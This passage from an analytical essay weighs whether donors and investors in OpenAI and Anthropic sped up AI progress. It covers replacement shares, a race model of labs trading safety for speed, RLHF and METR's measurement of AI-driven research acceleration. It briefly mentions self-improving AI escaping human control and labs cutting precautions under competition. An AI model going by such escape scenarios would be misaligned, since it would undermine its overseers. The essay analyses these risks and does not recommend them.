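Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later addressed this question in an online discussion, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next funds and created its profit-making arm earlier. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at effectively zero. He also remembered that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, welcomed Open Philanthropy's involvement but was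 relaxed about whether it joined.

The first part is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had already operated for more than a year. The relaxed tone also fits Open Philanthropy's account, in which OpenAI first asked about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support. Moskovitz is judging a grant of his own money, but he has also seen messages that his critics have not. It is still unclear whether the grant sped up OpenAI's work.

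### What happened when Musk stopped paying

Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of whether its work would have been funded anyway. Musk, a co-founder, was its largest early donor. When OpenAI launched, its other founders had planned to raise $100 million. By OpenAI's account, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion and promised by email to cover whatever nobody else provided. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he admitted in court that he ended up giving $38 million.

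In 2017, Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million after the founders refused to give him control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary. Altman testified that this left OpenAI with very little time before its money ran out (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In 2018, OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and raised just under $50 million (The Verge, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, 2026). The donors included LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, the games executive Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

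Excluding Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year, donations to OpenAI rose from about $23 million in 2017 to about $40 million in 2018. Donors more than made up for what Musk had withheld, which supports Moskovitz's argument. But OpenAI had asked for twice as much as it got. An organisation that is already raising all it can and falling short can't easily replace another $10 million from the same kind of donor, because anyone willing to give it has presumably been asked already.

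The other possible source of money was investors, and Moskovitz's account looks stronger here. The founders were discussing a profit-making subsidiary by the autumn of 2017 and, according to OpenAI's timeline, announced one in March 2019. Losing the grant might have pushed them to decide a year earlier. In that case, the grant may have slowed OpenAI's turn to commercial money and some of its later growth. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant.

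### Whether luck makes early money matter more

Another participant in the discussion wasn't satisfied. He argued that frontier research is unpredictable, so OpenAI in 2017 was like someone drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract huge investment, so more money buys more draws. A lab whose first experiment fails may give up on a promising idea if it can't afford to adjust the experiment and try again.

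By his figures, if OpenAI had raised only the $107 million that came from others, it would have had 107 draws and about a 66% chance of at least one success. The extra $30 million would have raised that chance to about 75%. If OpenAI could really have called on $1 billion, success would have been almost certain with or without the grant, and he accepted that the grant's effect would be small in that case.

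Moskovitz replied that success and failure were not the only outcomes. To make up for the missing grant, he argued, OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million at some price, which takes a far less impressive result than persuading a company to invest $1 billion. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, a pure research lab for most of its life, and had watched it raise money several times. That took an investor excited by the story and some smaller milestones. He added that OpenAI's first donors had promised up to $1 billion.

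The point about smaller sums is good and answers the worry that OpenAI might have collapsed. The point about the promised billion looks weak in hindsight, because its main guarantor had stopped paying by the end of the year, but someone deciding in March 2017 could reasonably have counted on at least part of the money.

The filings also give a rough upper limit on how much the grant sped up OpenAI's progress. In 2017 and 2018 OpenAI spent $80 million, of which the grant could have supplied $20 million. Without the grant or any replacement for it, OpenAI would have done about 18 months' work in those 24 months, if progress is proportional to money. So the grant put OpenAI at most about six months ahead by the end of 2018. If other funders would have replaced 80% of the money, the lead was at most a little over a month. AI as a whole would have gained less, unless OpenAI was doing something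 that no other lab would have tried. The urn argument is a reason to doubt the upper limit, since a single lucky result can add more progress than its share of the budget implies.

### What another donor could not have supplied

The money may have been easier to replace than Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Ben Hoffman, a critic of Open Philanthropy, noticed at the time that the grant was larger than all of the organisation's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as a safety project.

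An ordinary technology investor could have given the same amount, but an investor's approval would have meant much less to a researcher worried about AI risk. One participant in a later debate thought the work of people with such worries had mattered far more than the grant money. He guessed that their work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he did not think most of them had joined because of the grant. Other people he talked to thought the effect was smaller. But if he is even roughly right, a funder who calculates the replacement share for dollars alone leaves out the larger effect.

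### Anthropic's first round

The same question arises for the $124 million that Anthropic raised in May 2021, and the investors disagree about the answer. Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, says the company would have had no more trouble raising the same amount without him. In most of the alternatives he can imagine, venture capital firms fund Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. As he understood it, the founders wanted to keep the venture capitalists' profit motive out of their early strategy.

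Anjney Midha, another early investor, remembers it differently. According to the subtitle of the 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. An unofficial summary of the episode, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, adds that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that Anthropic had at first hoped to raise $500 million. The summary also credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close the round, but both invested later, so its details are unreliable.

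The 21 refusals are some evidence against Tallinn's view, but a start-up needs only a few investors to say yes, and Midha approached only some of the possible ones. He also has a reason to stress how unpopular his bet was.

The list of investors offers some evidence. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) names Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as participants in the first round. For the second round, Anthropic listed McClave, Tallinn and the Center again, alongside Bankman-Fried and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. None of these named investors is a venture capital firm. A partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined the board with the third round in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the market.

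That pattern fits both Midha's account, that few firms were interested, and Tallinn's, that the founders preferred other investors. Both may be partly right. The founders may have been able to raise money from venture capitalists, but more slowly or less of it. It would be rash to follow Tallinn in putting the replacement share for this round close to one.

Critics of the round put more weight on recruitment. They say that prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic, and that its well-known safety donors made the company look like the responsible choice when they invested. Tallinn finds it plausible that the investors helped with early hiring, though he isn't sure. Anthropic had only about 40 staff at the time of its second round, so a few good engineers could have made a real difference. But at least eleven of the first employees, including the Amodeis, had come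 from OpenAI together and presumably did not need persuading. Nobody has published evidence on how the rest decided.

### Investing in AI and giving away the profits

Tallinn describes his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He told Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". If another investor would have paid anyway, buying the shares first changes little about the technology, but it moves the profits from someone who would have kept them to someone who will spend them on safety. The policy therefore works best when the replacement share is high. Tallinn supports it with three premises:

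- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money.
- The richer he is, the more he gives.
- His giving is needed more if AI progresses quickly.

The first premise is much safer to assume now than it was for Anthropic in 2021. But it applies only to prominent founders, and an investor who specialises in backing people early will often meet founders before they are prominent.

The second is true of Tallinn as far as anyone can tell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave about $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he says roughly half of his giving doesn't appear in its list. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, which Tallinn calls a big constraint on his giving. He also accepts that the policy works poorly if powerful AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 may ease the problem for its early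 investors, five years after the first round. A donor who had put the same money into ordinary shares would also have had something to give away, so only the extra profit belongs in G, the term for safety work paid for out of returns.

Under the third premise, AI shares work like insurance. They should do well when AI advances quickly, which is when a safety donor most wants extra money. That is a sensible reason to own AI shares, but a donor can own them without funding a young lab. Shares in a listed chipmaker would also rise if AI boomed, the donor could sell them on any trading day, and the purchase price would go to the previous owner instead of paying for research. Tallinn's premise also assumes that money stays useful when progress is fast. If AI advances quickly enough, safety researchers may not have time to use the extra money.

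Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that people who worried about AI in private avoided doing anything about it in public. That is a failure of influence, so it doesn't affect the argument about replacement.

### If every concerned investor reasons this way

Suppose five investors who worry about AI each put $20 million into a $100 million round. If any one of them dropped out, the other four would cover the gap, so each concludes that the replacement share is 100% and that investing does no harm. But if all five stayed away, less worried investors would supply only $30 million. Together the five caused 70% of the round, even though no single investor's decision changed the total.

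Tallinn concedes that this criticism is fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), under which people should choose as if they were deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. He uses the term loosely, to mean judging a policy by what happens when a whole group of similar people follows it. He notes that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have in practice followed much the same policy as he has.

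Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for other reasons, did not want the objection to rest on this theory. He said researchers understand it too poorly for him to know how to apply it in practice. His best guess was that the theory links a person's choice to hardly anyone else's, because people differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethics and their trust in others, and don't follow any well-defined decision procedure. The group whose choices move with one's own might include few besides copies of oneself in other possible universes. Ordinary game theory seemed to him to work well enough between people.

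The objection does not depend on the theory. Tallinn led the round, and investors often follow a lead investor. Moskovitz, by one critic's account, invested on Karnofsky's advice. People who know each other, share advisers and read the same arguments influence one another in ordinary ways, so one refusal could have led to others. A funder in that position should estimate the replacement share for everyone likely to follow, and ask how much of the round would remain without them.

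The five investors were wrong to count each other as replacements and should have counted only outsiders. Even then, investing may be justified. If indifferent investors would have covered the whole round, a boycott by everyone who worried about AI would have changed only who owned the shares. Tallinn says that when he imagines a world in which he declined to invest, it doesn't look obviously better to him.

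### Who else pays for virology and for AI

Few funders besides NIH have supported the disputed part of virology. Even the Dutch team behind one of the 2011 bird flu projects had relied on NIH money. Companies pay for research on pathogens, but they have little reason to fund the riskiest experiments, which produce papers and warnings and nothing to sell. Other governments and charitable foundations could take over some of the work, but they would know that the American government had judged it too dangerous to fund. The less of the work others would fund, the more responsible NIH is for the added risk, and the more effective withdrawing its money would be.

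AI has moved far in the other direction, because the labs now have a great deal to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. The table shows how much $30 million, the size of the OpenAI grant, would have mattered at different times.

| Period | Compared with | Share that $30 million represents |
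|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | OpenAI's donations, $130.5 million | 23% |
| 2021 | Anthropic's first round, $124 million | 24% |
| October 2026 | All the money Anthropic had raised, $141 billion | 0.02% |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $30 million in revenue about every four hours. A grant of that size also buys less research than it used to. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the grant would have paid for six such runs. By early 2025, it would have covered less than a third of the cost of training OpenAI's latest model.

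A small share of the budget does not guarantee a high replacement share, since a small sum can be decisive when nobody else will pay. Here, though, the replacement share has probably risen as the budget share has fallen. A lab with $131 billion in hand would not change its research plans for lack of $30 million, and the backers it does depend on are commercial. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and notes worth $42 billion for Broadcom's chips carry 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

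Estimates from a half to nine-tenths are defensible for the share of the OpenAI grant that other funders would have replaced. The range for Anthropic's first round is at least as wide. For a philanthropic grant to an established frontier lab today, the share must be close to one.

New labs are harder to judge, and much depends on their legal form. EleutherAI, a non-profit lab with an annual budget under $3 million, turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if it gave up its charitable status. A commercial start-up with the same staff could evidently have raised the money from investors. A lab that insists on remaining a non-profit may still depend on a few donors, as OpenAI did.

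### Where the displaced money goes

A high replacement share is only partly reassuring, because the investor who loses the deal can still put the money into another frontier lab, leaving the industry with more than it would otherwise have had. The safety-motivated funder reduces what others spend on AI only if that money goes outside the industry, such as into housing. The simple model leaves this out because it treats replaced money as having no effect.

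Let d be the fraction of the displaced money that goes to other frontier labs. Each dollar from the funder then adds (1 − r) + r × d dollars to frontier AI as a whole, where r is the replacement share. If r is 90%, each dollar adds 10 cents when none of the displaced money goes to other labs, and 55 cents when half of it does.

Nobody has measured d, but it is unlikely to be near zero for investors who specialise in AI. Midha sits on the boards of Mistral, Black Forest Labs and several other AI companies, according to 20VC. If someone else had taken his place at Anthropic, he would probably have invested more in similar companies. The extra money hardly matters for a $30 million grant in 2026, whatever d is. In 2021, when a $124 million round could start a frontier lab, the extra money might have helped to start another.

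## How backing one lab can speed up the rest

Besides displacing money, backing one lab can affect the others because rivals react to what the recipient does. This is the critics' fourth premise. If a lab shows that a method works, others may copy it, hire faster or release a product sooner than planned. A dangerous capability could then arrive earlier even if the recipient was careful.

Critics most often cite OpenAI's work on language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 showed that such models became far more capable as they got larger. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, turned that finding into a popular product. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Google's leaders then declared a "code red" and merged the company's two AI labs, Meta put its resources into competing, and Chinese companies and investors began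 paying for very large models.

A funder can contribute to such a chain by five routes, which call for different evidence.

| Route | What would show that it sped up other labs |
|---|---|
| More computing power and staff | A project that the lab could start earlier because of the money, and that rivals then followed |
| Another competitor | An older lab that raised its budget or cut its testing time because of the new one |
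| Published results | Rivals that moved staff or chips to a line of work after reading about it, with no earlier plans to do so |
| Legitimacy | Recruits or investors who would have stayed away without the safety-minded backers |
| Safety techniques that help products sell | A product that would have failed or come later without the technique, with no rival close to inventing it |

### Computing power and the money that follows

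Hao reports that before GPT-3, researchers called a model large if they had trained it on a few dozen chips. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but the other leaders backed him.

Those chips came with Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, worth $1 billion, and not from a safety-motivated funder. Bill Gates had been the last to doubt the investment. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Open Philanthropy's grant, then in its third year, had helped to support OpenAI, and the demonstration helped to bring in more than 30 times as much money as the grant.

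How much of this to credit to the grant depends on what OpenAI would have cut if it had had less money. It was also paying for work on a robotic hand, which had constant hardware problems and progressed slowly. If OpenAI would have cut the hand first, the grant did little for language models. But many people at OpenAI doubted language models at the time, and if that work would have been cut first, the grant may have done a great deal for it. The grant was for general support, so its terms don't show which project depended on it.

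Rivals' reactions also add less to the effect than critics tend to assume. If the grant brought ChatGPT forward by one month, it brought forward Google's code red, and whatever followed from it, by at most one month too. The reaction spreads the acceleration across the industry but doesn't make it longer. This does not hold if, without the money, the lab would not exist or nobody would have tried what it tried.

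### One more competitor

Soon after Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that the money had gone to the thing most likely to make the problem worse. If OpenAI and DeepMind were doing work that led towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, then OpenAI's existence made a race more likely. DeepMind had enjoyed a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work. With a close competitor, it might skip safety steps for fear of coming second. OpenAI might then do the same, because it trusted itself more than it trusted DeepMind. The danger was greatest if AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

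Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was on that path. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and recruits away from groups that worked only on long-term safety. Language models have since made it look as though at least one of the labs was on that path.

Readers of the post objected that it described a race between two labs when there were at least six. Google Brain and the AI groups at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all predated OpenAI. Hoffman answered that Open Philanthropy, too, seemed to regard DeepMind as the only other serious institution. In a simple model of such races, a newcomer changes the race more in a field of two than in a field of five, so the number of labs matters.

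### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

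Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. A higher maximum μ makes skill matter more compared with risk-taking, because the advantage from skipping precautions is then relatively small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In their simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Every team then chooses the same safety level, where n is the number of teams:

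s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take complete precautions.

With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. That lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, which cancels the gain.

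Now a funder helps a third team enter. The same small cut in safety still brings a gain of 0.005, but the loss falls to about 0.003 because each team would have won only a third of the time anyway. Since the gain is now larger than the loss, the teams keep cutting safety until its level reaches one third, which raises the chance of a disaster from 50% to 67%. Each team is less careful because only the winner's care affects the outcome, and each is now less likely to win.

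The size of the effect depends heavily on the inputs:

| Chance of a disaster | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters little, high enmity (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Skill matters more, moderate enmity (μ = 2, e = 0.5) | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Under the first row's assumptions, a sixth team would raise the risk only from 80% to 83%. Hoffman's readers were therefore right that his argument is weaker when many labs already exist, although in this model a larger field is also more dangerous before another lab joins.

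Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In the first example with two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each knows exactly how capable the other is. A lab that publishes its test scores might therefore add to the risk even if nobody learns anything from them about how to build a model.

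The model also doesn't represent when the AI is built. Some team always builds it, and only which team and how carefully can vary. The model therefore supports the claim that rivals become less cautious, which belongs in R, the risk added by their reactions, but not the claim that they become faster. It assumes that one winner takes everything, that precautions always reduce a team's lead, and that no government or agreement enforces a minimum level of precaution.

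Safety-motivated funders would object most to the assumption that every team responds to pressure in the same way, since they hope to back one that won't. If a third team that always takes complete precautions joins the first example, it wins about 4% of the time, always safely. But the other two teams become less likely to win, so they lower their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48, and the chance of a disaster stays at almost exactly 50%. Even if the careful team had a head start of 0.5 in capability, the risk would fall only to about 47%. In this model, a newcomer that gives in to the competition raises the risk considerably, and a careful one lowers it only slightly unless it changes how its rivals behave.

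### Labs founded out of distrust

According to a 2025 critique of Anthropic, new competitors have arisen when people worried about one lab backed another, which later needed far more money from large technology companies. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which Google later bought. Elon Musk and Sam Altman distrusted DeepMind and founded OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues came to distrust Altman and founded Anthropic.

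In Hao's account, competition also directly affected when Anthropic was founded. The founders believed that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so they had to leave soon or lose the chance to compete. One person who left with Amodei said, "we're on a clock". This is good evidence that competition led them to start Anthropic sooner, but not that Anthropic's founding sped up other labs.

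The later evidence is mixed. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This did not prevent the boom that followed ChatGPT's release that November, though it meant that Anthropic's product did not start it. In the spring of 2023, journalists obtained a presentation to investors in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. It later released some features before OpenAI did, including the ability to take in about 75,000 words at once. The 2025 critic accepts that none of these releases was a major advance on the state of the art. Showing that they made rivals hurry would require internal documents like those behind Hao's account of Google.

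### Results that others copy

In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers published what they called scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Other labs could use the paper to estimate what they would get for their money. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper, which the critic regards as capability work by people who called themselves safety researchers.

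Other labs read it and the work that followed. DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3, Hao reports, and partly because of a memo from Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety team. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for more resources too, but their leaders refused. Chinese companies treated the new models as an addition to their existing research. Most executives acted only after ChatGPT's release.

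For DeepMind, this nearly meets the standard of evidence set out in the table. For the other labs, it suggests that papers persuade researchers, while successful products persuade the people who control the budget. Amodei wanted to build GPT-3 quickly and then hold it back, which would have limited the effect on budgets, but OpenAI sold access to it within months.

The critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed. That estimate covers the effect of the whole organisation, including Microsoft's money and the work of people outside the safety community, such as Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford. It can't be applied directly to a donor whose grant put OpenAI about six months ahead at most, assuming nobody else would have provided the money.

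In 2011, the US biosecurity board also worried that others would copy the experiments in the bird flu papers. Like AI labs, virologists might repeat a rival's work, but they have no product to rush to market.

### Reputation

Hoffman feared that OpenAI would dominate the public image of AI safety and so draw money and talent away from pure safety groups, as newcomers who wanted to help would end up there. One of his readers saw the same reputation as an advantage. The reader argued that people had often ignored MIRI, a small institute devoted to long-term AI safety, but would listen to similar warnings from an organisation that did impressive capability research.

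A famous lab can persuade a student that AI is dangerous and then hire that student to make AI more powerful. Separating these two effects would require asking early employees what they would otherwise have done and checking how many ended up on capability work.

### The dispute over human feedback

The standard example of safety research that sped up products is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two examples of a model's behaviour. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the first then trains to score well on those predictions. Paul Christiano and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, published the method with others in 2017. They used it to teach programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the programs did.

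Safety researchers wanted such a method because nobody can write down most human goals as a formula. Companies want it too, because a model that does what people ask is easier to sell. The method also gave safety researchers a motive to build larger models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that his team needed a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak, so he and other safety researchers helped train its successors.

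The critic of Anthropic argues that RLHF made these models safe on the surface, and therefore fit to sell, without solving the harder problem of controlling a much more capable system. Christiano defends the method by arguing that avoiding it would have caused trouble later, because people would have gone on underestimating what the models could do. Progress would then have been slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed.

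The critic also says that any company in OpenAI's position would probably have trained its models in similar ways, because customers and regulators would have insisted. Microsoft, for example, had to rein in its own chatbot after the public reacted badly to it. He therefore gives the inventors of these methods little credit for safety. But if he is right, then by the same reasoning chatbots would soon have become saleable without the inventors, who also deserve little blame for the acceleration.

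Nobody knows how soon another lab would have developed something equivalent, so the length of the acceleration is also unknown. The episode still matters for funders who think they can avoid speeding up AI by restricting a grant to safety work, because they would have to ask whether a successful result would help sell the next model.

### Three reasons to accept some acceleration

Some defenders of backing a lab argue that, even if it speeds up AI, a careful lab near the front can raise everyone's standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stricter safeguards. Leading companies then had to outline similar policies before that autumn's AI summit in Britain, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published theirs. This is evidence that rivals can copy caution as well as capability, though a voluntary policy is easy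 to rewrite. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below, and later dropped that promise. The strategy also has an inherent drawback, because the lab has to keep up with its competitors for them to pay attention to it.

Another defence is that slower progress now can lead to a sudden jump later, because chips improve whether or not anyone trains a large model on them. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and the labs hold back for six, the next model can use eight times as much for the same money. People would then have little time to adapt. Christiano guessed that this "hardware overhang" was real, and that reducing it had done more good than all the extra safety work slower progress would have allowed.

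The 2025 critic replies that the labs' demand increased the stock of chips it was supposed to use up. Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia increased production. Labs can both use up chips and cause more to be made, and which effect is larger depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from AI. The overhang argument is therefore more convincing for 2017, when AI labs were minor customers, than for 2026, when chipmakers build for them.

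The remaining defence is that keeping out people who worry about AI risk would leave the work to those who don't. One of Hoffman's readers thought in 2017 that the race was already on. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, and the reader expected Asian governments to respond. He thought OpenAI added very little to the race by comparison, and he welcomed its contribution to safety.

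Hao's reporting is evidence against part of this prediction. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else committed that much money to enlarging language models before ChatGPT. So the boom was probably not inevitable when Open Philanthropy made its grant. The argument from inevitability is much stronger today, because many rich companies with no special interest in safety would continue if the worried staff of one lab resigned.

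### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best measurement of acceleration at a frontier lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

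The estimate that the pace has doubled is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other labs' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work.

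METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. But researchers also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs raises it by 100%. When both double, AI assistance accounts for less than half of the gain, and the rest comes from chips.

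If AI assistance causes nearly all of the acceleration in AI, its pace now depends mainly on how good the models already are, but if chips account for much of it, the pace still depends on money. The sums involved are now far larger than philanthropy supplies, however. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. The companies spend much of that revenue on computing power.

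Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports the critics' claim about published results, since a company that knows its own methods in detail thinks rivals would gain from reading about them. It also shows that a lab can prevent this by withholding the information, though outsiders then cannot check the estimate.

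### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold.

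On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the announcement is partly a forecast. It is still unusual evidence, because a company about to sell shares was acknowledging that a danger it had itself identified was near.

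### "Not a safe AI company"

Eight days later, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also said the company used "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", which describes the legitimacy route. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

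The statement's signatories agree more about Anthropic than about AI in general. They include Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival lab xAI. Their signatures show that prominent people with very different views dispute Anthropic's claim to be the careful company. They aren't evidence that Anthropic sped up its rivals, and the statement contains no estimate of how much it might have.

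Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day, and the company raised more than $81 billion, about 650 times as much as in its first funding round. If Anthropic had needed a reputation for safety to attract that money, one might have expected a public attack on that reputation to hurt the sale. Investors may not have believed the critics, or they may have cared only about profits.

### What this means for the early funders

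METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but judging Anthropic's 2021 funders requires comparing today's industry with what it would have been if they had refused to invest. Anthropic's founders might have raised the money elsewhere, stayed at OpenAI or joined another lab. In some of those cases, their skills would have sped up a competitor instead.

Any acceleration the early funders caused stays the same when Anthropic's pace doubles. If they brought its whole development forward by two months, each capability still arrives two months earlier, however fast the company is moving. But at twice the pace, those two months contain as much progress as four months used to, so losing them may set preparation back further. In the simple model, A stays the same and c goes up.

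The early money would matter more if it had changed how fast the industry grows, for example by creating a competitor that pushed every other lab to spend more each year. Its effect would then build up over time instead of staying at two months. Critics need to show such an effect to hold a $124 million round responsible for much of what happened by 2026. So far they have shown that labs react to one another, most clearly after ChatGPT, but not that the labs would have reacted much less if Anthropic had started later or with other people's money.

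## What influence the money buys, and what it costs in independence

Even if the early funders sped up AI only slightly, their money had to achieve something to justify the added risk. The funders usually say it bought influence over how a lab behaves. The critics' fifth premise is that this influence is weak. Some critics add that labs also influence their funders, who become slower to criticise a lab where they have friends or money.

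### The case for the OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) thought its $30 million would probably do some good simply by supporting OpenAI, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and good basic research.

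Open Philanthropy based the grant on the scenario in which it thought its AI work would matter most, where transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence in that scenario than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It did not trust its predictions beyond ten years, so it preferred a close relationship with an important lab to any particular line of research. It also hoped to learn about the field, get to know top researchers and make safety work more respectable.

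Open Philanthropy said it would spend a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact", so a disappointing result would not prove the bet was foolish. But a lab important enough to do enormous good could also do enormous harm, and Open Philanthropy didn't compare the two chances in its published case. It expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, and said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking.

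### How the partnership turned out

Open Philanthropy set itself three questions for later:

- Has the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI does, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Is OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far do OpenAI's leaders agree with Open Philanthropy about the risks?

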